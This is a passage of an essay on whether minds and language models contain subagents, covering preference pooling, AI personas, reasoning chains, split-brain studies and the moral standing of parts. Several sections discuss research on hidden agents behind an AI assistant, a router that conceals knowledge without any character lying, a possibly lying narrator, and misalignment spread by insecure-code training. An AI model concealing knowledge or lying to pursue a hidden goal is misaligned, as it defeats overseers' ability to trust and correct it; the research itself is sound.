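Each part's score rises from −0.375 to −0.360. The first part reads less and cooks more than it would like, but it gains more from the extra walking than it loses from those changes. If the whole instead let each part decide half the time, it would walk 90 per cent of the time and read and cook 5 per cent each, and each part's score would fall to −0.417. Lee and colleagues compare this method to choosing a dictator at random, and prove that it can never make some parts better off without making others worse off.

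They also prove that two different parts can't both gain if there are only two possible outcomes. Suppose the choice is between walking and reading. The combined probability of walking must lie between the two parts' own probabilities, so it is higher than one part's and lower than the other's. For both to gain, the part that walks less would have to prefer walking and the part that walks more would have to prefer reading, which is impossible. With three or more outcomes, both can gain, as the example shows, though for some sets of agents no choice of weights lets them all gain.

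This makes precise Jan Kulveit's hope that each of his parts gets more of what it wants by belonging to him. Oddly, though, the first part would score −0.105 on this measure if the whole only walked, which is better than it scores under its own distribution. So it apparently wants a life without reading, even though it would spend 8 per cent of its time reading if it were in charge. Lee and colleagues chose the measure because training a neural network usually means raising the logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer, which is a good reason to use it for neural networks but a much weaker one for people.

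### A committee or one fussy diner

In 2019 Wentworth suggested that human behaviour approximates the choices of a committee of utility maximisers, and that this gives a theoretical basis for the idea of competing subagents in the mind. A commenter on his essay doubted that the mind needs unanimous agreement, and another replied that it may be enough if some parts can block a particular decision. Eric's protectors, who could overrule his planner but not always one another, would fit this.

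The theorem supports this idea less than it seems to, because it shows only that someone with incomplete preferences chooses *as if* a committee had to agree. There may be no committee. Suppose a single diner judges pizzas by taste and value, and swaps only for one that is at least as good on both. If his two scores match the two members' utilities, he will make the same choices as the committee. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) notes that some economic examples do involve a decision-maker made up of several agents. But *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* points out that preferences can also be incomplete because a person's beliefs are incomplete.

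The theorem doesn't determine how many members the committee has, even though Dubra and colleagues show that the set of utility functions is unique in a certain sense. If a two-member committee gains a third member whose utilities are the average of the other two's, she will never block anything that they both accept, so the committee's choices stay the same.

Choices can still rule out some explanations. Consider a diner who values pepperoni and mushroom at 2.5 each and improved pepperoni at 2.6, but dislikes change enough to subtract 0.5 from the value of any new pizza. He would give up anchovy for either pepperoni or mushroom and then keep what he had. He would also refuse to swap mushroom for improved pepperoni, so he passes the test that seemed to reveal incomplete preferences. But he would refuse to swap ordinary pepperoni for improved pepperoni too, because the 0.1 gain is smaller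 than the 0.5 he subtracts for changing, whereas the committee would accept that swap.

We can distinguish the committee from the diner with two standards only if the parts can do more than approve or object. The order of the offers decides which pizza the committee gets, and the first member is better off by 1 if pepperoni comes first. If she has a goal of her own and can choose her means, she will ask the waiter to bring pepperoni first, and ask the kitchen if he refuses. The second member will try to reach them before she does. The diner's concern for taste will never try to reorder the offers at the expense of his concern for value.

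## Characters inside a language model

If a language model has parts with different goals, training must have created them, because the model starts with a single training objective. The two pizza eaters, by contrast, had different tastes before they formed a committee.

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pre-training, its developers feed it books, web pages and code, and adjust it to assign higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. Millions of people wrote that text for many different purposes. In post-training, the developers give the network conversations between a user and an assistant, and adjust it to make the assistant's replies more helpful and less harmful.

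A network can predict people better if it represents what they want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a story that a pre-trained model completed. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, and David, who wants the job himself, gives her a lukewarm reference. The story makes sense only if its writer keeps track of both characters' plans at once.

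But a crime novelist doesn't have to want anybody dead to work out how a poisoner would escape the police. Unlike the sales department's standard, which decides what the department does, David's ambition affects only what the network writes about him.

### Why training might produce several goals

An earlier form of the idea concerned a single learned goal. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and others asked in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* when training a network would produce mesa-optimizers, like the one in Demski and Garrabrant's example whose goal was to knead dough.

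Ryan Kidd, who works on AI safety, set them aside in *Selection processes for subagents* (2022) and asked why ordinary training might produce several goal-directed parts side by side. He offers five conjectures:

- An animal that can't yet tell how strong a predator is has no time to plan a fight first and an escape afterwards. It may plan both at once in separate circuits.
- Training may find four small circuits, each serving one goal, more easily than one large circuit that serves all four.
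- A brain that has to predict how several people will bargain may run a small model of each person, and those models may begin to influence its own decisions.
- If an animal always needs food but meets predators only now and then, two separate systems may be easier to learn than one. A fault in one also leaves the other working.
- A part that looks for flaws in another part's proposals may improve the result.

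Kidd describes these ideas as rough thoughts, and he doesn't consider it settled that even human brains contain subagents. He suggests testing the first idea by hiding a decisive fact from a network until its last layer, to see whether it prepares several answers in separate parts of the network. A positive result would show separate plans but not necessarily separate goals, since fighting and fleeing can both serve the goal of survival.

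The conjecture about bargaining fits language models best, because they spend pre-training predicting people. But it doesn't explain when a model of someone else's goals would start to influence the network's own decisions, a large gap that Kidd lists as an open question. Post-training may fill this gap, because it takes a character the network could already predict and makes that character answer the user.

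### A helper and its antagonist

The method that combined the glutton and the ascetic suits language models well, since a language model already is a probability distribution over what comes next. Lee and colleagues combine agents by a logarithmic pool:

$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}.$$

Here $P_i(o)$ is the probability that agent $i$ gives to outcome $o$, the weights $\beta_i$ add up to 1, and $Z$ makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

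Suppose a user is rude, and the model can reply kindly, bluntly or cruelly. A helper favours these replies in the ratio 100 : 10 : 1, an antagonist favours them in the ratio 1 : 10 : 100, and an indifferent character favours none of them. Their weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. We can use the ratios directly, because dividing by $Z$ removes any constant factor:

- kind: 100^0.6 × 1^0.2 × 1^0.2 = 15.8
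- blunt: 10^0.6 × 10^0.2 × 1^0.2 = 6.3
- cruel: 1^0.6 × 100^0.2 × 1^0.2 = 2.5

The total is about 24.7, so the model replies kindly 64 per cent of the time, bluntly 26 per cent and cruelly 10 per cent.

The helper and the antagonist both lose in this arrangement. On Lee and colleagues' measure, the helper's score falls from −0.35 to −1.16 and the antagonist's from −0.35 to −3.65. To prove that every member of a group can gain, they construct a group whose members nearly always choose the same outcome, but each have a rare favourite of their own. The pair who both spent most of their free time walking were such a group. Even when every member gains, a member may itself consist of two smaller agents, one of which loses.

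The paper also proposes an explanation for the "Waluigi effect", named after the malicious counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's games. After training gives a model a desirable trait, the opposite behaviour can become easier to elicit. In our example, suppose we raise the helper's weight to 0.7.

| Helper, antagonist, indifferent | Kind | Blunt | Cruel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 64% | 26% | 10% |
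| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 71% | 22% | 7% |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 64% | 26% | 10% |

If the model's behaviour has to stay the same, the antagonist's weight must also rise, from 0.2 to 0.3. Lee and colleagues prove a general version for small changes. If behaviour shifts less than the helper's extra weight alone would shift it, then characters allied with the helper must lose weight, characters opposed to it must gain weight, or both. Their simplest version assumes that there is one antagonist and that no other character loses weight, and concludes that the antagonist gains. It can't apply as written, because the weights would then add up to more than 1. In our example, the extra weight comes from the indifferent character.

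Holding behaviour nearly constant makes some sense, since developers often penalise a model for drifting too far from its earlier version. But a developer who wants a kinder model wants its behaviour to change, and can strengthen the helper while weakening the indifferent character, as in the second row. Lee and colleagues also prove that, for a small enough change, bringing out the antagonist and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening the helper alone. Both results are about the mathematical model, and Lee and colleagues describe names like "Luigi" as heuristic.

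### Finding an antagonist in any helper

A stronger reason for caution is the theorem that let us split one creature into a glutton and an ascetic, or into countless other pairs. A related theorem lets us choose some of the subagents in advance. For example, we can insist that half of our helper is the antagonist. The other half must then be a saint who favours kind, blunt and cruel replies in the ratio 10,000 : 10 : 0.01. With equal weights, the two combine to give

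$$\sqrt{1 \times 10{,}000} = 100, \qquad \sqrt{10 \times 10} = 10, \qquad \sqrt{100 \times 0.01} = 1,$$

which is the helper again. We have learned nothing about the helper by "finding" the antagonist in it, because the same arithmetic would find one in any character that isn't absolutely certain to avoid some reply.

Such splits are especially easy in a language model. Its last step adds up a score for each token and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them. So if we split each score into two parts in any way, the output is a logarithmic pool of two "agents", one of which might do little except place commas. As with the glutton, better evidence would be a mechanism that researchers can find and change.

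### Turning a character up or down

Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, hypothesize that pre-training teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Under this hypothesis, which they call the persona selection model, we can predict most of what an AI assistant does from the Assistant's traits.

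Some of the evidence for characters inside a language model comes from how bad habits spread. A model trained to put security holes in its code may also say it wants to harm people, though the training examples were only about code. This makes sense if training shifted the model towards the kind of character who would sabotage code. If the users in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code, the training no longer has this broad effect, since a helpful character would write such code on request.

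Marks and colleagues report that in 2025 Miles Wang and others found a feature (a recurring pattern in a network's internal activity) that strongly controlled such shifts in GPT-4o. The bad behaviour increased when they strengthened the feature and decreased when they suppressed it. The feature was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters, which suggests that training had reused a character type the network had already learned. Another team, led by Christina Lu, found an axis in models' internal activity with the Assistant near one end. The axis was already present in models that had only been pre-trained, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

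These features are better evidence than a factorisation because researchers can alter them. But a feature that makes a model crueller might represent a trait of whichever character is speaking, rather than a separate part with its own goal. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different characters use the same mechanisms to judge what is good.

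Researchers asked the model Gemma-3-27B to choose between two tasks at a time from a pool of 6,000, and used its choices to estimate how much it valued each task. They then trained a probe, which takes a weighted sum of the network's internal activity, to predict these values. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated at about 0.87 with the values estimated from the model's choices.

The researchers had trained the probe only on the default Assistant. They then told the model to play other characters, including an evil one whose preferences had a slight negative correlation with the Assistant's (−0.15). The probe's predictions had a positive correlation with the evil character's preferences (0.24), whereas a probe that had learned only what the Assistant likes should have produced a slightly negative one. The positive correlation was weak, accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation,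 but across seven characters, a probe trained on any one of them predicted each of the others' preferences better than the similarity of their preferences would suggest.

Gilg and colleagues also changed the choices directly. They pushed the network's activity along the probe's direction while it processed one task, and in the opposite direction while it processed the other. Averaged across six characters, the chance of choosing the first task rose from about 5 per cent with the strongest push against it to about 95 per cent with the strongest push in its favour. In open-ended conversation, the same kind of push seemed to make the evil character more evil.

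So the characters share at least some of the machinery for evaluating options, and the active character determines what that machinery favours. This is more like one accounts department reporting to a new chief executive than like two departments with different goals. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may instead track obedience to the instruction to play a character, but they found that steering could make the model choose tasks that went against those instructions. They found no clear sign of a fixed set of preferences shared by all the characters, which one might expect if a single agent were playing them all.

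### Is anyone behind the Assistant?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for all of an AI assistant's goal-directed behaviour. On one view, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for reasons of its own. People who hold this view often call the agent a shoggoth, after the shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims. On an intermediate view, the network also has a simple router that learns when to bring out each character.

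A system with a router can pursue an aim that none of its characters has. In an example from the paper, a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever somebody mentions the 2024 Olympics. Bob doesn't know what happened there, so the system would hide what it knows without either character lying.

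The router would be a poor candidate for a subagent if it only matched words, because it would then be like a thermostat and keep doing the same thing even if someone reversed its effect, for instance by giving Bob the Olympic results. It would be a better candidate if, once Bob had the results, it looked for another character who didn't know them.

Most text from post-trained models gives little sign of an agent behind the Assistant. Outside a conversation, these models usually continue a text much as pre-trained models do. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it treated the request as a line in a computer file and continued the file instead of writing the poem.

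One experiment found the Assistant's preferences in text the model wrote as the user. The user says that a coin flip will decide which task to set. Heads means working out the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The text stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. In 50 versions with different tasks and with the sides swapped, it generally favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred. The pre-trained network it came from typically gave each result a probability of about half.

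The Assistant may not be rigging the coin, even though it looks that way. Marks and colleagues point out that the network as a whole may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, or may have learned to predict outcomes that the Assistant prefers. The Assistant's traits may also have spread to everything the network writes. None of these explanations requires the Assistant to notice that the user is speaking and intervene.

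### Several voices in one answer

Some models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and it often reads like an argument between several people. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with four ordinary ones on 8,262 problems. Another AI model counted the questions, disagreements and changes of perspective in each chain. The two reasoning models produced far more of these, even after the researchers adjusted for the length of the chains.

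The judge also divided each chain among the voices it detected. When DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite a sentence about flinging hatred into a fire, the judge found seven voices, including one that proposed vivid wordings and one that objected when a wording added something new. To check the judge, Kim and colleagues removed the speakers' names from 1,196 human debates and asked it who had said what. Its accuracy was 82 per cent in debates with two speakers and 69 per cent in debates with four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so this doesn't show that the judge can tell two people from one person arguing with herself.

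Kim and colleagues then intervened in a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They chose a feature associated with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and fell to 23.8 per cent when they pushed the feature the other way. Strengthening the feature led to more disagreement between perspectives in the model's reasoning, but also to more checking of results. They estimate that checking and similar strategies account for less than a quarter of the improvement. The rest could come from the disagreement, or from some other effect of the feature that they didn't measure.

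They also trained a small model with rewards only for correct answers and the right format, and it began to ask itself questions and contradict itself more often. Other copies first learned from examples written as either dialogues or monologues. After 40 steps of training, the dialogue version solved about 38 per cent of the puzzles and the monologue version 28 per cent. With a different base model, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 per cent.

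This fits Kidd's conjecture that parts that criticise one another can improve performance. But all the voices earn the same reward for the same correct answer. In the first of these training runs, changes of perspective became less common after about step 160, as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them. So the voices look more like a method the model uses while the method helps than like subagents with their own goals. A voice with its own goal would keep objecting even after its objections began to make the model's answers less accurate. Kim and colleagues don't report a test of that. They also decline to say whether such reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining a discussion.

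### Taking turns or acting at the same time

The characters that Gilg and colleagues studied took turns, one for each prompt, much as Cheever's morning and afternoon interests did. The voices in a chain of reasoning also take turns, but much faster. Two parts could pursue different ends at the same time only if one kept its goal, and acted on it, while the other was speaking.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that almost nothing lasts from one token to the next except the text so far and the unchanging network. If so, a silent character would have nowhere to keep a goal. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) reply that the network also reuses the stored results of its earlier processing. In the model Llama 3 70B, a prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to the previous hundred. Information about what Linda wants can therefore persist while the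 network writes what David does. But it may persist only because it helps to predict the story, and Linda's goal might have no other influence on the text.

A variant of the coin-flip experiment could look for such an influence. The evil character would narrate a coin toss that decides whether it or the Assistant speaks next. If only the speaker's preferences count, the evil character should usually win. If the Assistant usually wins, it may be trying to return, or its traits may just have carried over into the narration.

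An experimenter could separate these explanations by creating cases where the Assistant returns only if the narrator lies. If the Assistant's traits are leaking into the narration, they should make it more honest. If lies instead became more common exactly where they helped the Assistant return, leakage would be an unlikely explanation, and a silent part with its own goal would be a serious possibility. A lack of lies would be weaker evidence, since the Assistant might want to return but be too honest to lie for it.

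## Split brains and the moral standing of parts

In some epilepsy patients, an operation has largely cut off one half of the brain from the other, so researchers can come close to questioning one half without the other receiving the question. Nobody can question a silent character in a language model this way, because the speaking character reads the question too.

The corpus callosum is a band of nerve fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons sometimes cut it as a last resort to stop seizures from spreading between them. Most patients then behave normally in everyday life, but their hemispheres no longer share much of the information from the eyes and hands. Each hemisphere receives visual input from the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left hemisphere can produce speech.

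To test the right hemisphere, an experimenter asks the patient to look at a dot and flashes a word to the left of it, too briefly for the eyes to move. The patient then answers with the left hand. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which "hot" appears on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient reports seeing only "dog" but draws a fire with the left hand, and does not combine the words into "hot dog". Michael Miller told UC Santa Barbara's news service that patients also can't name a comb they feel with the left hand, but run it through their hair if someone tells them to use it.

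### Automobile race or draftsman

*A Divided Mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977) describes tests of a boy known as P.S., whose right hemisphere had unusually good language. It couldn't speak, but he could spell answers with Scrabble letters using his left hand. The examiner asked aloud, "If you had your choice, what blank would you pick?" and flashed the word "job" to the left of the dot P.S. was looking at. P.S. spelled "automobile race". He couldn't say which word had appeared, so his speaking hemisphere apparently didn't know the question was about jobs. Shortly after the session, someone asked him aloud what he would like to do for a living. He said, "Oh, be a draftsman, I guess", as he often had before.

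The neuroscientist Donald MacKay had argued that a split brain isn't a split mind unless each half has its own way of valuing events and setting goals. LeDoux and colleagues tested this more directly by flashing 16 words to each hemisphere and asking P.S. to point to a rating. In the first session, the right hemisphere's ratings were consistently more negative than the left's. About a month later, with a new list and a five-point scale for liking, the hemispheres gave the same rating to 12 of the 16 words. P.S. was calm on the day the ratings agreed and hard to manage on the day they didn't, but two days are weak evidence of a link.

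The ratings are better evidence than the jobs, because both hemispheres faced the same task. The two questions about jobs were worded differently, and plenty of boys with intact brains would say "racing driver" if they could have any job at all, but something more sensible if asked what they would like to do for a living. The hemispheres' ratings of "drafting" also differed by only one point. P.S. spelled mainly with his left hand, but his right hand sometimes helped. LeDoux and colleagues also mention nothing that would have stopped his left hemisphere from seeing the letters as he laid them out.

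Still, his answer was not a reflex. He could have spelled anything, and he found an unusual way to express a preference he couldn't say aloud. This supports the claim that a part of a brain can have its own standard and vary how it tries to meet it. It doesn't show a fully deliberate preference, because nobody saw the right hemisphere compare the consequences of racing and drafting, or do anything to become a racing driver. A stronger test would have offered each hemisphere a choice between a ticket to a race and a set of drawing instruments. If the left hand had kept taking race tickets after P.S. said aloud that he was saving up for the instruments, his right hemisphere would have met all three conditions for a subagent.

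LeDoux and colleagues stress that P.S. was a special case, so he is evidence of what can exist in a right hemisphere, not of what normally exists there. He had severe seizures from the left side of his brain at about age two, and no other split-brain patient known at the time had as much language in the right hemisphere.

### One perceiver or two

*Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (Pinto, Neville and colleagues, 2017) challenged the textbook account with five experiments on two patients. The patients answered verbally or by pointing, according to The Psychologist. They couldn't compare a shape on the left with a shape on the right, as the textbooks predict. But they could tell whether something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and they reported its location, orientation and identity well above chance. It made no difference whether they answered aloud,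 with the left hand or with the right, even when they were confident they had seen the shape. Pinto and colleagues conclude that the operation splits perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) think the hemispheres may simply have been giving each other cues. A small eye or face movement might be enough to tell one hemisphere which of a few possible shapes the other has seen. MacKay and a co-author demonstrated an open version of this in 1982. They flashed a digit to the left of the dot, the patient guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until he got it right. This looks like a conversation between two minds, but it could also be one mind that knows the digit and has trouble saying it.

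Time since surgery may also matter. Pinto's patients had their operations decades earlier, and Discover reports that the team itself suggested their brains might have found new ways to share information. Bekir and colleagues tested a newer group of patients. Surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum in three of them but left about a centimetre at the back in a fourth, BT.

| Correct answers | BT (1 cm left) | TJ (full cut) | NR (full cut) | LJ (full cut) |
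|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing where a finger was touched, using the same hand | 10 of 10 | 26 of 26 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 4 |
| Showing it with the other hand | 10 of 10 | 4 of 30 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Naming an object in the right hand | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Naming an object in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

TJ's results are the clearest. She insisted that she felt nothing when an object was in her left hand, although she could locate every touch on that hand when she answered with the same hand. Bekir and colleagues see no sign of the unity that Pinto's team reported in the three patients with a full cut. Some of their numbers are too small to support strong conclusions. They count BT's four objects out of five as an intact result and NR's three out of five as a disconnected one, a difference of a single object. Volz and Gazzaniga also co-wrote the paper,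 so it isn't an independent assessment of their dispute with Pinto.

These experiments tested what patients could perceive and report, not what each hemisphere wanted. They leave open whether the hemispheres have different goals, because a single perceiver might still have two systems that favour different jobs, and two perceivers might agree about everything. Researchers from both sides have since accepted that the evidence can't establish how many conscious agents a split brain contains. One proposed test comes closer to the question of goals. The patient would choose freely among four options, each signalled by imagining a different thing, while a brain scanner read the choice from both hemispheres at once. If the hemispheres chose independently, their choices would match on about 10 of 40 trials, whereas a single chooser should produce matches on nearly all of them.

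### What a severed half says about an intact brain

BT had lost most of his corpus callosum, yet he behaved as though it were intact. Tyler Santander and others report in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025) that brain scans showed coordinated activity between the hemispheres in patients who kept even a centimetre of the corpus callosum, and that only a complete cut disrupted this coordination. Lukas Volz, who worked on the scans, had expected a partial cut to disrupt the networks that had used the severed fibres.

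So a hemisphere seems to behave independently only when it is almost completely isolated, and no large part of an intact brain is that isolated. When a court breaks up a firm, each half soon has its own chief executive and plans, but this doesn't show that the old firm had two chief executives. Before the operation, P.S.'s right hemisphere may have had its own ambitions, or it may equally have had only the mechanisms for forming ambitions, which served the whole boy until the surgeon separated the hemispheres.

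LeDoux and colleagues wondered whether similar conflicts go on in normal brains, but nobody has found a good way to check. In the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017), Pinto says no technique can isolate large subsystems in healthy brains. Doctors can anaesthetise one hemisphere before surgery to find out which side controls speech, but that only shows what the other hemisphere can do alone, not what it does when both are awake.

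### Does a part's goal matter morally?

Whether it would be bad for anyone if P.S. became a draftsman depends on what gives a being moral standing, that is, what makes its interests count for their own sake.

On one common view, moral standing requires consciousness. In a report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of helping people and animals, Joe Gottlieb assumes that only beings with conscious states that feel good or bad can be better or worse off. Having a goal isn't enough, because unconscious processes can produce very sophisticated behaviour. P.S.'s right hemisphere would count separately only if it were a separate subject with its own feelings. The maze worker and the simulated animal's hunger learner would not count, however often they failed, unless someone could show that they feel something when they fail.

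Others think that simple desires are enough. Brian Tomasik, who writes the website Reducing Suffering, gives an extremely small weight to the preferences of ordinary computer processes. He thinks a system that evaluates alternatives has a better claim to a preference than one that only gives a fixed response, which is roughly the difference between a deliberate preference and a reflex. On this view, the maze worker would count slightly, at least while it is learning, and P.S.'s right hemisphere would count whether or not it is conscious. But it is hard to decide which systems to exclude. Tomasik points out that two electrons that repel each other also act as if they preferred to be apart, and electrons vastly outnumber animals.

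One could also hold that only the whole counts, so that a frustrated impulse matters only if it makes the person's life worse. This is plausible for a brain but wrong for a firm, whose salespeople matter more than the firm does. Defenders of this view therefore need a reason to treat brains differently. Some consciousness researchers supply one with "anti-nesting" principles, under which a conscious system can't be made of other conscious systems. Another Rethink Priorities report, *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?* by Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, traces the idea to a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in which a billion people in China use two-way radios to copy the workings of one human brain for an hour. If the whole is conscious and nesting is impossible, the billion people must lose consciousness while they work the radios, which is absurd. Anyone who accepts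 an anti-nesting principle therefore has to deny that the whole is conscious.

Split-brain patients pose another problem for this view. P.S.'s two hemispheres each count separately if the operation left two wholes, but not if it left one, and the view gives us no way to determine how many it left.

### When the whole gains and a part loses

Tomasik uses Block's example to show that the welfare of a whole can differ from that of its parts. The people working the radios might be exhausted and miserable while the brain they are copying is happy and relaxed. He calls parts that might suffer in this way "suffering subroutines".

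Tomasik's example from the human brain relies on global workspace theory. On this theory, groups of neural processes form coalitions that compete to broadcast their message to the rest of the brain, and the winning message becomes conscious. Suppose someone sees a garden hose that looks like a snake. One coalition favours running away and another favours treating it as a hose. If the second wins, the person relaxes, but the first has failed to achieve its goal. Tomasik also quotes a blogger who had decided that a smear test was worth a few minutes of pain, but said that another part of her didn't care about the reasons. Her decision to have the test might not count as that part's consent.

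Tomasik's other main case is a computer's operating system, which sometimes shuts down a process before it has finished. This helps the computer as a whole, but the process is too simple to take that into account, and its goal goes unmet. He compares the process to a slow runner who gets caught by a predator. The runner's death may improve the species, but that doesn't make it any better for the runner.

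These cases show a loss of welfare only if failing to reach a goal is bad for the part, and Tomasik himself has doubts about this.

### Wanting to win or only reporting

When one signal inside an agent loses to another, the loss may not frustrate any desire. Tomasik considers a network in which several output neurons each score an action, and the network takes the action with the highest score. We could say that each neuron wants its own action to happen, or that it aims only to report how good the action looks, in which case losing does not frustrate it. The same ambiguity exists for job applicants, but with them we can look for more evidence that they want the job, such as a gift to the selection committee.

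By this standard, there is little reason to think the hunger learner loses anything when the animal goes to drink, because it only reports hunger and never learns to exaggerate it. The snake coalition is a harder case. Tomasik suggests that it would look more like something that wanted to escape if it had already begun to raise the heart rate or teach the brain to avoid such places. A coalition that changed its tactics after losing would have an even clearer preference. But he isn't sure that real coalitions do either.

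He proposes to weigh all the interpretations instead of choosing one:

$$\text{value}(P) = \sum_i \text{value}(C_i) \times \text{plausibility}(P, C_i).$$

Here $P$ is a physical process, each $C_i$ is a concept that might describe it, and the plausibilities add up to 1. Suppose that a frustrated desire has a value of −10 and a mere report has a value of 0. If the snake coalition is 10 per cent plausible as a desire and 90 per cent plausible as a report, its defeat has a value of −1. Someone who considered it only 1 per cent plausible as a desire would get −0.1. The formula shows that the two people disagree about plausibility, but it can't settle who is right, and Tomasik accepts that the plausibilities are partly subjective.

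Counting preferences also raises a problem. In another of his examples, 20 processes write in turn to the same region of a hard disk, each erasing what the previous one wrote.

| What each process is taken to want | Satisfied | Frustrated |
|---|---|---|
| Its own pattern stays for as long as the disk lasts | 1 | 19 |
| Its own pattern stays forever | 0 | 20 |
| The disk has some pattern on it while the disk lasts | 20 | 0 |

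The events are the same in every row, but the total ranges from complete success to complete failure. Tomasik concludes that any claim about whether the world contains more frustration than satisfaction depends on an arbitrary choice about how to count.

The choice is less arbitrary for parts that do more than these processes. A program that writes to a disk and then stops does nothing to favour one row over another. A backup program that checks its file every hour and restores it from another disk if it has changed is clearly aiming to keep that particular pattern. Evidence that a part has a goal also helps to show what the goal is, so the parts whose preferences are hardest to count are also the weakest candidates for having any.

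### More than one subject in a body

In *What if We Contain Multiple Morally Relevant Subjects?*, Crummett (2022) argues that ordinary adults may contain what he calls non-agential subjects. Such a subject has experiences that matter morally, but it isn't responsible for some or all of what the person deliberately does. He claims only that these subjects are a live possibility with surprising consequences for ethics. For example, if a thief's brain contains a subject that had no part in the theft, a prison sentence also punishes someone innocent. Consent to surgery raises a similar problem if one subject signs the form and another feels the pain.

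Split brains are the most natural place to look for a second subject. The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter has argued that they contain two subjects, because each hemisphere can support experience and neither has access to the other's. Gottlieb objects that this confuses two kinds of unity. Experiences have access unity if the person can report them and reason with them together. They have phenomenal unity if there is something it is like to have them together. TJ's failure to name the object in her left hand shows a lack of access unity, but a single subject might still have felt the object without being able to say so.

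Gottlieb gives a probability of up to 0.1 to the claim that split-brain patients house more than one subject. He also considers octopuses, whose arms do much of their own processing, and gives a probability of at most 0.025 to the idea that an octopus normally houses nine subjects, one for the central brain and one for each arm. An amputated arm will pull away from a pin, but so will the leg of a person who can't feel the pin because their spinal cord is severed. In experiments with injured octopuses, the central brain seems to have processed the pain. Gottlieb thinks an octopus may feel this pain "in the arm but not by the arm".

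Gottlieb's highest figures give an average of 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 subjects for a split-brain patient and 0.025 × 9 + 0.975 × 1 = 1.2 for an octopus. He assumes that each animal is one subject unless there is strong evidence for more. Someone who doesn't start from that assumption could reasonably arrive at higher numbers, especially for the patients.

*How to Live in the Moment* (2025) notes that philosophers still dispute whether the split-brain findings show a disunity of experience or only of access, but it treats such findings as the kind of evidence that could in principle decide these questions. Birds have no close equivalent of the corpus callosum, and some researchers have called them natural split brains. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025) says this analogy is overstated. If it held fully, a chicken might count as two subjects, which would matter a great deal when comparing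 the welfare of chickens and people.

### Counting the same pain twice

Fischer and colleagues examine a more radical version of the idea, that every brain contains many conscious subsystems whose experiences the person can't report. They set out the argument like this:

1. Some subsystems of the brain would be conscious if they operated in isolation.
2. A subsystem that would be conscious in isolation is also conscious as part of a larger conscious system.
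3. So some subsystems of the brain are conscious.

A split brain can support only the first premise. The same is true of *Hemispheric disparity theory* (2026), which holds that each hemisphere has all the neural machinery that consciousness needs. BT's case makes the second premise doubtful, because a hemisphere with a centimetre of its connections left did not behave like a separate system.

The second premise also implies a bizarre number of subjects in one brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and it would still be conscious if it lost any one of them. By the second premise, the brain minus any one neuron is therefore already conscious. That makes about 86 billion subjects who share nearly all of their neurons, and a single headache would hurt every one of them. Tomasik raises the same difficulty when he asks whether his whole body minus his nose is a subroutine.

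Fischer and colleagues avoid this in their calculations by assuming that the subsystems don't overlap. But each subsystem still overlaps with the whole brain, so adding the person's pain to her parts' pain may count some of it twice. Accountants avoid the same problem in a group of companies by counting each subsidiary's profit once in the group's accounts, which works because the group's profit consists of the same dollars. It isn't clear that a person's pain consists of her parts' pain in that way. In Block's example it plainly doesn't, since the whole is happy while its members are miserable, so there we should count both the whole's happiness and its members' misery. In Tomasik's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), a sceptic asks how to count and weigh minds inside minds inside minds, and Tomasik's own character replies that more intelligent descendants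 may have to work it out.

Integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, gives a rule for counting subjects. A system is more integrated the more strongly its parts depend on one another, and it is a subject only if no overlapping system is more integrated. An intact brain therefore contains one subject, and a completely divided brain contains two. The rule prevents double counting, but it also implies that if a surgeon cut the corpus callosum one fibre at a time, cutting one particular fibre would turn one subject into two. Some other theories allow a divided brain to have a single mind.

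### Why not act on it anyway?

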